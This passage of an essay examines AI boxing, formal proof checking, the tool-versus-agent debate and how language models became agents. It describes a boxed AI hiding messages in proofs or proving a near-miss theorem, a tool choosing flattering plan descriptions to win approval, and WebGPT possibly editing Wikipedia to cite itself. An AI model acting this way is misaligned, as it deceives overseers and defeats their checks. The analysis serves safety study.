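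Formal proofs allow the same kind of check on much harder problems. Mathematicians usually leave out steps that other experts can fill in. In a formal proof, every step follows from stated axioms by fixed rules, and a program called a proof assistant checks each one. The part of the program that has to be trustworthy can be small enough for people to examine closely, and another team can recheck the proof with its own program. Alice could then rely on a theorem without being able to follow its proof.

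In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) worried that a boxed oracle could give answers that were hard to verify, and use them to carry out intricate plans without its user knowing. They proposed linking mathematical calculation software to proof assistants, so that people could trust the results more. They wrote that producing a formal proof at the time was often harder than the most rigorous ordinary mathematics, so people mostly used proof assistants to verify hardware and critical software.

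Nobody can check a new drug in this way, because nobody has a complete description of the human body from which to prove the drug safe, so people have to test it. If 3,000 volunteers take it for a year and none of them suffers a particular injury, the true rate of that injury could still be about 1 in 1,000, and the trial provides no evidence about the tenth year. Trials protect reasonably well against unintended harm, but less well against a designer who knows how long the trial will last and can choose an effect that appears later.

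Large programs present a similar difficulty. Testers can try only some of the possible inputs, and a hidden function might respond to just one 64-bit number. A tester who tried a million numbers a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. Reviewers might find the function by reading the code, if the program were short enough. Engineers can also prove that a program does what it should, but they first need an exact statement of what it should do. They can often write one for a small component, but there is usually none for millions of lines of commercial software, and writing it would be an enormous job.

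### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The release is a good example of people receiving more answers from an AI than they can easily judge, though OpenAI was not testing a box.

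OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was also publishing versions of "many of the proofs" in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42 per cent. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain mistakes. By contrast, all ten results it published that August had Lean proofs, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

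The warning proved right within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The blogger thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three came from a group of manuscripts without Lean proofs. OpenAI also had to repair fourteen other manuscripts. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for new mathematics.

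Three withdrawals are too few to measure how much Lean helps, and errors are found only where somebody looks. Still, experts are worried about the same part of the collection. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the proofs nobody has checked in Lean. In late November, the article still put the formalised share of the main results at about 42 per cent.

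Even a valid Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, so somebody has to check that this is the statement people wanted to prove. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the new results.

A Lean proof may not match the paper it accompanies. In September OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen believes the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

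That mismatch was probably harmless, but a hostile AI in a box could use one to cheat, by proving a true theorem that closely resembles the one Alice needs. People can prevent this by writing the formal statement themselves before they ask for a proof. This takes skill, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Writing it themselves also ensures that people choose the question, which may not have happened in OpenAI's case. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed some of its own problems, and that OpenAI did not answer a magazine's question about it.

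If the statement is right and the Lean proof is complete, people can use a result they don't understand. This matters because some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Checking by experts is much slower than checking in Lean. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, but did not publish its 1,147 pages. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with them and, according to Hindustan Times, wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

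### What the keepers can let out

Even a correct proof can carry a hidden message. The same theorem may have many valid proofs, and an AI could encode information in which one it chooses, just as Lampson's program could hide data in a bill. The keepers can prevent this by sending the proof to a separate checking machine and letting out only the result. If people wrote the statement to be proved, they then receive only one bit, which tells them whether the proof passed. They would lose any new ideas in the proof, which mathematicians often value more than the theorem.

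A true answer can still be dangerous. For example, a correct proof that some method quickly factors very large numbers would help its owner break much of the encryption that protects bank accounts. The proof assistant checks only the logic, so people would have to think about the consequences before asking the question.

Despite these limits, the objection that a safely boxed AI would be useless is weak when people can check its answers independently. The AI could settle mathematical questions or prove that a small piece of security software has no flaws of a given kind, without anyone having to trust it. Its operators might even use such proofs to build a better box. Having the AI choose from a list is useful too, as long as people can accept every item on it.

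The objection is strong for open-ended inventions. If an AI produces a drug or a machine that no human could have designed, people may be unable to tell whether it does only what they wanted. Ordinary testing would probably be enough if the AI were honest, but its keepers boxed it because they didn't know whether it was. Experts may be able to understand a drug once they see it, even if they could not have designed it, and then Alice can refuse a suspicious step. If they still can't understand it, she has to trust the AI or throw away the recipe.

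The drug company could therefore have the boxed AI rank known compounds and prove that the dosing software was correct, while chemists designed anything new. That might be worth a lot of money, but it would not give the company the cure that nobody could have found without the AI. A rival willing to follow the sixty steps might get that cure first.

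## Is a tool safer than an agent?

Alice could not trust the sixty steps because nobody knew the boxed AI's goals. Karnofsky's tool is meant to remove that problem. A program without goals would have no reason to hide anything in the recipe, so nobody would need to box it.

### Karnofsky's case

Karnofsky used Google Maps as an example of a tool. It scores possible routes, and the user does the driving. It isn't trying to maximise anything in the world, so tricking the driver would serve no purpose. Karnofsky called it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception.

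In a later email in Karnofsky and Tallinn, he expanded his two-line program into a fuller sketch of a highly capable tool. In words, the program does the following:

1. Work out what the user wants, and turn it into a measure that gives every outcome a score.
2. Take each possible action in turn and predict its outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. Score the outcome, and remember the action if it beats the best so far.
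4. Report the best action, with a display that breaks it into parts and shows what would happen at different times.

An agent would differ only in the last step. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction in step 2 had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He compared this prediction to arithmetic. Once people understood how to make computers add, computers overtook them almost immediately, without rewriting their own code.

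He also thought, without great confidence, that intelligence always involves scoring possible actions before taking any. If programmers can separate the scoring from the acting, they can leave the acting out. Since practically all existing software could run this way, he argued that a tool should be the "default picture" of advanced AI, and that anyone who expected an agent should explain why. The forum post *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023) later treated this as a testable forecast. The forecast could be wrong without affecting his claim about safety, because programmers might build agents even if tools were safer.

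Karnofsky preferred tools mainly because people can test them and correct their mistakes. He put the chance of disaster from the Singularity Institute's planned agent above 90 per cent, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. With a tool, people could ask what an agent with certain goals would do, read the prediction, and change the goals before building the agent.

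### Tallinn's short addition

Tallinn accepted that someone could build such a program, but he thought it would be unstable. Anyone could attach a short "master" program that queries the tool for the best action, carries it out and repeats. In his example, the master program repeatedly queries the tool for what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The master program needs no intelligence, and the tool still has no goal of its own, but together they are an agent.

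Karnofsky conceded that the addition would "probably though not definitely" be that easy. He doubted that a program which could only send data could accomplish as much as a well-funded person. But he relied mostly on people's good sense. Hooking Google Maps up to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", he wrote, and people would connect a tool to the world only when they were very confident it was safe. He thought even a greedy owner would have the tool design superweapons and read its advice rather than let it act freely, since an AI acting freely would endanger its owner too.

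The car example has become less convincing. A year after it appeared, Yudkowsky pointed out that AI programmers were generally more interested in self-driving cars than in "just" making Google Maps.

Tallinn's argument shows that whoever builds a tool has also built most of an agent, so the safety lasts only until someone with access adds the missing part. In a system based on a language model, that part is the scaffold, which takes far less work to make than the model. The argument doesn't show that a tool is dangerous while it remains a tool.

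Tallinn also expected developers to use an early version of the program to improve its own code. Karnofsky answered that they could put a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and end up with a better tool. He added that a program able to improve its own general intelligence would probably already be so useful that its owners would not need to take the risk.

Their other disagreement was about the prediction step. Tallinn asked what would happen if the tool were given a very hard question, such as whether a given program ever halts, and what would keep the calculation from having harmful side effects, like taking over more and more computers to find the answer. Karnofsky replied that people estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, and that he couldn't see how applying a formula to fixed data would interfere with the world. Tallinn thought the prediction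 function was a "rug" with all the problems swept under it. Karnofsky seems right about ordinary code on a machine with limited memory and no network connection. But then some of the safety comes from the machine's restrictions, which are a form of boxing.

Tallinn summed up Karnofsky's view as at least 99 per cent confidence in three claims together: the first AGI would be a tool, its calculations would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position but was close enough. Tallinn gave the combination less than 10 per cent, and probably less than 1 per cent. If the three claims were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only about half. Karnofsky needed near-certainty to argue that the institute's research had little value, but he could be much less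 confident and still hold that tools are safer than agents.

### Yudkowsky on prediction and explanation

Yudkowsky, answering for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), argued that Karnofsky's code left four difficult parts unexplained: understanding what the user wants, predicting what an action will do, finding a good plan without examining every possible one, and explaining that plan to the user. An agent needs most of the same parts, so a tool's builders would have to solve many of the same safety problems.

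Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show why finding a plan is hard. Anyone can work out where a given series of turns leads, but by his account it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a method that solves every position in at most 20. A program that plans drug trials couldn't check every plan either. It would return one that scores well, and which one it found would depend on its search method as well as the user's request. To do better than people, it might also have to do original research and write new programs, which is much more than scoring a list of routes.

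Explaining the plan is hard because the user can't read the whole calculation. Yudkowsky's example was the chess computer Deep Blue. If it advises moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A summary has to leave out nearly all of them, so the program needs a rule for what to include. In Yudkowsky's attempt at such a rule, the program would model the user and the world, predict how well the user's beliefs would match the facts after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis, which means it would be choosing its words for their effect on a person.

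The rule used to score a tool's answers matters a great deal. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program is scored on the accuracy of its report. It tells him that he will certainly die soon. In despair he kills himself, which makes the report accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. A program scored on the outcome instead might say something false to steer the user towards whatever it counts as good. If it were scored on the user's happiness, for example, it might persuade him to take drugs.

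Yudkowsky wanted to show that "Just make suggestions—don't do anything!" is an English sentence and not yet a design. He didn't claim that any one of these failures was certain. His objection is strong against a program that chooses explanations by predicting how people will react, but weaker against a fixed display, such as a line on a map, which programmers can design without modelling the driver's mind. However, a fixed display may not be able to explain a plan with thousands of parts.

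He also disputed the "default picture", arguing that most software doesn't make suggestions to people. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car applies its stability control, and trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds. People mostly notice the small part of software that communicates with them. These examples weaken Karnofsky's claim about what programmers usually build, though many such programs could be slowed down to display a proposed action and wait for approval.

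Yudkowsky allowed that a tool might turn out to be the best approach. He had also tried to say exactly how much safety it adds to have a person approve an AI's suggestion, but admitted that he had not made much progress.

### A plan that passes review

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the danger lies in the search for plans. He assumed that a powerful tool would search a huge range of possibilities for one that meets some criterion. The search can find a plan that meets the criterion in a way nobody intended, and that plan can do harm even if a person has to carry it out.

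Suppose the drug company has 100,000 patients and asks a tool which treatment plan will lower their average blood pressure most after one year. The tool predicts ten years of results for every plan it considers. Its summary shows only the score and the serious injuries in the first year, because the programmers thought a busy manager would want a short report. The figures below are invented.

| Plan | Average fall after one year, in points | Serious injuries in year one (in the summary) | Kidney failures in years two to ten (not in the summary) |
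|---|---|---|---|
| Double everyone's dose | 16 | 6,000 | 100 |
| Add a second compound | 14 | 5 | 3,000 |
| Keep the usual dose and send reminders | 8 | 4 | 10 |

The tool first reports the double dose. The manager rejects it because 6,000 people would be hurt, many by fainting and falling. She sets a limit of ten injuries in the first year and runs the calculation again, much as a driver might tell Google Maps to avoid motorways. The tool then reports the second compound, with a predicted drop of 14 points and five injuries. She approves it, and over the following nine years 3,000 patients suffer kidney failure.

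An agent told to maximise the same score would have doubled everyone's dose. The manager prevented that, and Karnofsky could fairly count it as a success for tools. But she couldn't reject a side effect she didn't know about. The program had no motive to deceive her, and every figure she saw was correct. Her limit may even have made a hidden harm more likely, because it ruled out only plans that do their damage early.

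The second plan was dangerous as soon as it appeared on her screen, because a competent person with good intentions was likely to follow it. Karnofsky had told Tallinn that he thought a tool would be safe if well-meaning people used it and let others check what they were doing. The manager's good intentions don't prevent the harm, and colleagues who read the same summary would miss the same side effect.

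She could have asked for the ten-year figures, and the tool would have given them to her. That is an advantage over a system that hides its predictions. A doctor would probably have thought to ask in this case. But people are less likely to ask about a kind of harm nobody has seen before, and they can't ask for every prediction when there are millions.

Armstrong reached a similar conclusion in *Tools versus agents* (2012), writing that the ability to summarise seems to be "nearly the entirety of the problem". He expected the best plans to look like lists of unremarkable tasks, such as funding a certain laboratory or sending a politician an email, whose combined effect nobody could see without help. People can't choose the best summary by comparing several if they don't know what the summaries leave out. They could test the program on small problems, but summarising those well would not guarantee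 that it could summarise plans that change the whole future. Armstrong thought spot checks were better than nothing but gave little security.

### Which dangers approval removes

Human approval works well against harms that people can recognise in time. It stops plans with obviously terrible results, and no plan goes ahead while everyone is asleep or on holiday. People can also abandon a plan partway through. Armstrong imagined a disguised plan for killing everybody, one person after another. An agent could carry on, but people following the instructions would become suspicious after the first victim or two and stop. Similarly, the drug company might notice failing kidneys in the second year and withdraw the compound before most of the damage was done.

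Requiring a user's approval does not protect against a user who wants the harm, because that user will approve it. It also does not protect against harm that nobody notices until it is permanent, or against side effects of the calculation itself.

Armstrong then used the same example against tools. A tool wouldn't rank a murderous plan highly if people would abandon it early, because the plan wouldn't achieve its goal. The highest-ranked plans would be ones that people never want to stop, or don't want to stop until it is too late. He concluded that users would in effect be asking the tool for seductive plans.

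Whether he is right depends on how the tool scores a plan. It could score what would happen if people carried the plan out in full, or what would happen if the tool showed it to them, including the chance that they refuse.

In the earlier example of the manager, assume that blood pressure stays the same if she refuses. Doubling the dose scores 16 if carried out in full, and adding the second compound scores 14. If the tool instead scores the effect of showing her each plan, and there is a 1 per cent chance that she approves the double dose, that plan scores only 0.16. A plain description of the second compound with a 90 per cent chance of approval scores 12.6. A more flattering description with a 99 per cent chance scores 13.86, so the tool picks it, whereas flattery would not raise the score under the first scoring method.

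Katja Grace made this distinction in *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs* (2014), part of an online reading group she ran on Bostrom's book. She suggested building a tool that searches for a plan rather than for words to say to the user. A high-scoring plan that sounds awful would then keep its score, so users would see it and reject it. They might still overlook something perverse in a plan, as the manager did, but the tool would not have designed the plan to hide it. This answers much of Armstrong's argument.

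Armstrong had raised a difficulty with the first method too. The tool must predict what would happen if people carried out a plan that they would never carry out. Researchers had no satisfactory theory of such predictions, and he feared that a tool might attach meaningless descriptions to plans it predicted people would refuse. Another of his worries applies to both methods. Many plans will work better if a very capable AI supervises them, so even a tool with no desire for influence will tend to recommend plans that bring people back to it for more advice.

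### A difference of kind or degree

The difference in safety between a tool and an agent is mostly one of degree, though the distinction looks sharpest in Karnofsky's code, where changing the last step turns one into the other. How much safety a person's approval adds depends on what the person understands and has time to check. A manager who can follow every step of a plan has real control over it. If she approves whatever the system ranks first, the system is hardly different from an agent that uses her to carry out its actions.

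A deeper difference between tools and agents may be how they choose their output. A program that selects words for what they will make people do is already acting on the world, even if it can only print text. One that selects a description for its accuracy, without considering how anyone will react, is much closer to what Karnofsky wanted. Grace gave the example of a tool that is given its user's plan and describes the main consequences. If it did this by transforming the information it receives, without searching through plans, as it might, Bostrom's argument would not apply to it in the same way.

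People can't tell whether a system is a tool or an agent just from the fact that it only gives advice. Karnofsky pictured programmers who had written the scoring rule themselves and could read it, but the developers of a neural network don't write the rule and may not know what training has produced. A commenter in Grace's group reported a warning from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that people might try and fail to write a program that doesn't pursue a goal. If developers reward a network for answers that users like, they are rewarding it for its effect on people, even if they call the product a tool.

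Bostrom thought an openly agent-like design could be easier to predict than a tool. If its builders kept its values separate from its beliefs, they would know where to look for the criteria it uses to choose its actions. A tool without this separation might be harder to inspect. This favours a carefully designed agent over an opaque tool, but few developers would know how to build an agent whose values they could read.

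Karnofsky considered tools dangerous but "much safer than agents", while Armstrong thought they were only slightly safer. They were partly talking about different systems. Armstrong assumed a superintelligent tool, but Karnofsky, as a commenter on Armstrong's post suspected, had something less powerful and more transparent in mind. Karnofsky's judgement is more convincing for a system whose plans experts can follow. As plans become harder to understand, the tool loses much of its advantage, though it still has fewer opportunities to act than an agent.

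Those missing opportunities can matter a lot. Suppose an agent running a drug trial takes 10,000 steps, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of doing serious harm. The chance of at least one serious harm is then about 63 per cent. If the system only proposes the steps, and a doctor catches nine out of ten harmful ones, the chance falls to just under 10 per cent. If all the harmful steps look harmless to her, it stays at 63 per cent. Even at a minute each, checking 10,000 steps would take her about four weeks of full-time work, and whoever is paying for the trial will be tempted to let her check fewer.

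## Why did AI tools become agents?

Gwern argues that customers get more from an AI system that acts than from one that only advises. For example, a doctor would need about four weeks to check 10,000 steps of a drug trial, and a company saves that time by letting the system run unattended. Gwern also argues that a system that can act learns and reasons better. For these two reasons, Gwern disagrees with Karnofsky, who had expected sensible people to keep advanced AI as an adviser.

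### The slow human step

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the unchanged parts come to take up most of the time. Gwern applies this to a program that trades shares in fractions of a second. If a human reviewer causes half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast.

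Suppose the doctor in the drug trial takes one minute to approve each step, while the AI gets faster at preparing it.

| AI's time per step | Total with approval | Total without approval | Speed-up from removing the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 9 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 2 times |
| 6 seconds | 66 seconds | 6 seconds | 11 times |

The doctor's speed stays the same as the AI improves, so the company gains more by removing her. The AI's plans are also likely to become harder for her to check, so the company will probably be most tempted to remove her when checking is most difficult.

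Human approval can also eventually stop making the results better. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, sometimes just a click on the wrong square. Chess players find out quickly whether their interventions help, while a manager who approves treatment plans may have to wait years.

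Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about hacking may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. The argument is about what buyers will prefer. A buyer keeps the savings from an agent, while other people may suffer much of the harm if it goes badly wrong.

### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to observe, how long to compute, and what to try next.

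Suppose a laboratory wants to know at what concentration a compound starts to kill cells, and there are 1,024 possible answers. A program that chooses its own tests can start in the middle, rule out half the remaining range with each test, and find the answer in 10 tests. A program given results for randomly picked concentrations would typically need more than a thousand. Gwern cites theoretical work with the same pattern. In a simple case, a program needs roughly 1/ε random examples to reduce its error to ε, but only roughly log(1/ε) if it can pick them.

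Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which took it to about professional level. Playing against itself then made it better than any human, because it could explore positions that no human game had contained. Similarly, a record of random robot arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, so a program that only studied the record would have no success to learn from. A system that can try a movement and adjust the next one will eventually succeed.

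An agent can always choose to only give advice, so the best agent must perform at least as well as the best tool. Gwern notes that this proof depends on the agent having enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also covers only performance, and an agent that could limit itself to advice may not do so.

The argument's weakness is that Gwern counts very different things as actions. One is attention, a mechanism that lets a neural network give some parts of its input more weight than others. A program that concentrates on the most relevant page of a toxicology report has not done anything to the world, and Karnofsky could accept it in a tool. AlphaGo played against itself only on simulated boards. In the cell experiment, a person could approve every test, since there are only ten. The argument is convincing about letting a system make choices while it computes and trains, but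 it supports giving the system an email account only when the system needs information it can't get otherwise. Gwern also mentions that Drexler, whose faith in confinement Vinge had attacked, argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win commercially despite the advantages of agency.

### How a text predictor becomes an agent

The large language models of the early 2020s started out close to Karnofsky's tool, since they took in text and produced text. Tallinn had predicted that somebody would attach a short master program to such a tool. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, described a version of that program which developers still use. It works as a loop:

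1. The scaffold gives the model a text that contains the task, some worked examples and a record of everything so far.
2. The model continues the text. It may write a thought, such as "I need to know which hospitals have free beds", followed by a command.
3. The scaffold recognises the command and executes it with real software.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the record and returns to the first step, until the model writes a command to finish or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

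Yao and colleagues write an agent's record at step *t* as *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. The agent's policy, π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), gives the probability of each possible next action given that record. A language model already assigns probabilities to possible next text, so it can serve as the policy if the actions are text. Yao and colleagues also count thoughts as actions, although a thought changes only the record.

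The researchers tested the loop on PaLM-540B, a Google language model, without changing its weights. The model learned the format from a few worked examples in its input. It had to answer questions that required two or more Wikipedia passages (the HotpotQA test) and judge whether Wikipedia supported a claim (the Fever test). It could search for an article, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer.

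| Method | HotpotQA, % correct | Fever, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reason in writing, without Wikipedia | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Use Wikipedia, without written reasoning | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| Do both | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Best mixture of the loop and repeated reasoning from memory | 35.1 | 64.6 |

Being able to act did not always improve results. On HotpotQA, the loop alone did slightly worse than reasoning from memory. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures and found invented facts in 56 per cent of those from reasoning alone and in none of those from the loop. But in the loop, the model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action, and 23 per cent of the loop's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful.

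The loop did much better on tasks that consist of actions. In a text game about household chores and a simulated online shop, its success rates were 34 and 10 percentage points higher than those of systems trained on thousands of examples. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the reason, using experiments to argue that the performance came from the close similarity between the worked examples and the test problems, not from mixing thoughts with actions. Either way, a few examples and a simple scaffold were enough to turn a text predictor into an agent.

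Worked examples teach a model what a command looks like, but don't make it reliable over a long job. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right and one mistake ruins the job, a 100-step job succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. If each step has a 99.9 per cent chance, the job succeeds 90 per cent of the time. To complete long jobs reliably, an agent has to make fewer mistakes, or notice and repair them.

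Developers improve this with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times inside the loop, and a program or another model scores the final result, for instance by checking whether its code passes a set of tests. The training then adjusts the weights so that the choices in high-scoring attempts become more likely. Over many tasks, the model can learn to check its work or abandon an approach that isn't working, behaviors that human demonstrations may rarely show. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* links the recent speed of progress on long tasks to growing spending on this kind of training, and predicts that progress will slow once the training takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget.

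Reinforcement learning also weakens Karnofsky's claim that describing such a program as wanting something is a category error. Training on long tasks rewards a model for achieving a result by any method that scores well, whereas text prediction rewards it for matching what people wrote.

### What developers connected, and why

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, could answer questions only from what it had learned in training. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave it a text-based web browser so that its answers could draw on the web and include references, which would let people judge their accuracy without doing their own research. The model could search the web with Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote passages as references. It learned from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser, and from about 21,500 comparisons in which people judged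 which of two answers was better. People preferred its best answers to the demonstrators' answers 56 per cent of the time.

OpenAI gave WebGPT very little access to the web. The model could not fill in forms, so it could not post anything. Nakano and colleagues warned that a model that could post might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. Even if no human demonstrator had ever done this, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behavior once the model tried it by chance. They considered the risk from WebGPT very low, but wrote that the burden of proving safety should rise as models become more capable, even for web access during training.

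ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 as a text-only chatbot. Less than four months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced that it could connect to other software, because users had been asking for this and because a model limited to its training data was out of date. The announcement described three kinds of access:

- A browser could retrieve web pages but not submit forms.
- A code interpreter could run programs the model wrote, in a sandbox with no internet connection.
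- Plugins from a dozen companies, including Expedia, Instacart and Slack, could look things up or carry out limited actions when the user asked.

OpenAI had found in tests that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and bypass safety restrictions. It also acknowledged that cutting off internet access made its code sandbox less useful, but called this the right "initial" trade-off.

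Customers were not impressed at first. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, reported in June that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said plugins had not yet found a real market. Willison used the browser and the code interpreter every day but none of the plugins made by other companies. He agreed with another writer that people who know what they want can often get it faster with a few clicks on a website. Gwern's economic argument depends on agents being good enough to save people time, and in 2023 most were not.

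Independent programmers were less cautious than OpenAI. In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, which took a goal from its user and had GPT-4 break it into subtasks, search the web, save files and run code. It appealed to people because they could state a goal once and leave. By default the user had to approve every action, but they could switch this off, which the instructions warned was risky. Auto-GPT often got stuck repeating the same steps, but it showed that OpenAI's customers could turn its model into an agent without waiting for OpenAI. Anyone with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, can do this without a developer's permission.

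AI companies next let models use computers as people do. Anthropic released a test version in October 2024, and OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. The model receives a picture of the screen, and the scaffold carries out the clicks and keystrokes the model chooses. This let models use the many programs that have buttons for people but no interface for other software. Operator could fill in forms and place orders, which WebGPT and the first ChatGPT browser could not do, although it handed control back to the user for passwords and payments.

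Coding agents received deeper access to users' computers. Anthropic's Claude Code, first released in February 2025, can read and edit a programmer's project files, run commands on the machine and upload finished code to a shared repository. OpenAI's Codex is similar. Programming suits agents because computers can test code quickly, which helps in training and lets customers catch many errors. Claude Code normally requires the user's approval before it changes a file or runs a risky command, but its developers also provided a setting, with "dangerously" in its name, that skips this step.

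In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same commercial motive. An AI that can read someone's email and use the web is worth more to that person, so companies connect it to as much data as they can. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this produces far more interactions than people can monitor.

At peak times, two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. A researcher who had to approve every step of that work would have no time left for their own.

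### What the agents can do

The most widely cited measure of agents comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR measures length by how long a human expert takes, not by how long the AI runs. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these approximate values:

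| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last value is very uncertain. METR (2026) had expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR could not tell where the model's limit was and gave a range of 5 to 66 hours. METR reported that March that leaving out the publicly available tasks would reduce the model's horizon by 40 per cent. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

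A 50 per cent success rate is also a low standard. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that such a chart does not measure reliability. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if the user can easily reject its failures, as with code that comes with tests, but it would be terrible for setting drug doses.

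The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that a computer can score all of them, that none requires dealing with other agents, and that very few penalise mistakes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compares METR's results with data from inside two companies. Models doing real work succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for impossible or badly worded requests. When METR's chart is extended to newer models using their scores on a general index of AI capability, it gives horizons 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast, which explains some of the gap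 but not all of it.

OpenAI's own data still show rapid improvement. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the company's agents went from completing 23 to 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring the training of other models, but at only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, Infobae reports.

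Agents don't always save money either. METR compared how much it cost people and AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model in a public project. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The Decoder reports that agents gave better value than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model.

Some forecasters expect agents to take over much more of this research soon. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on AI research. Todd projected that Anthropic's model Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research might be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The forecast depends on the trend continuing.

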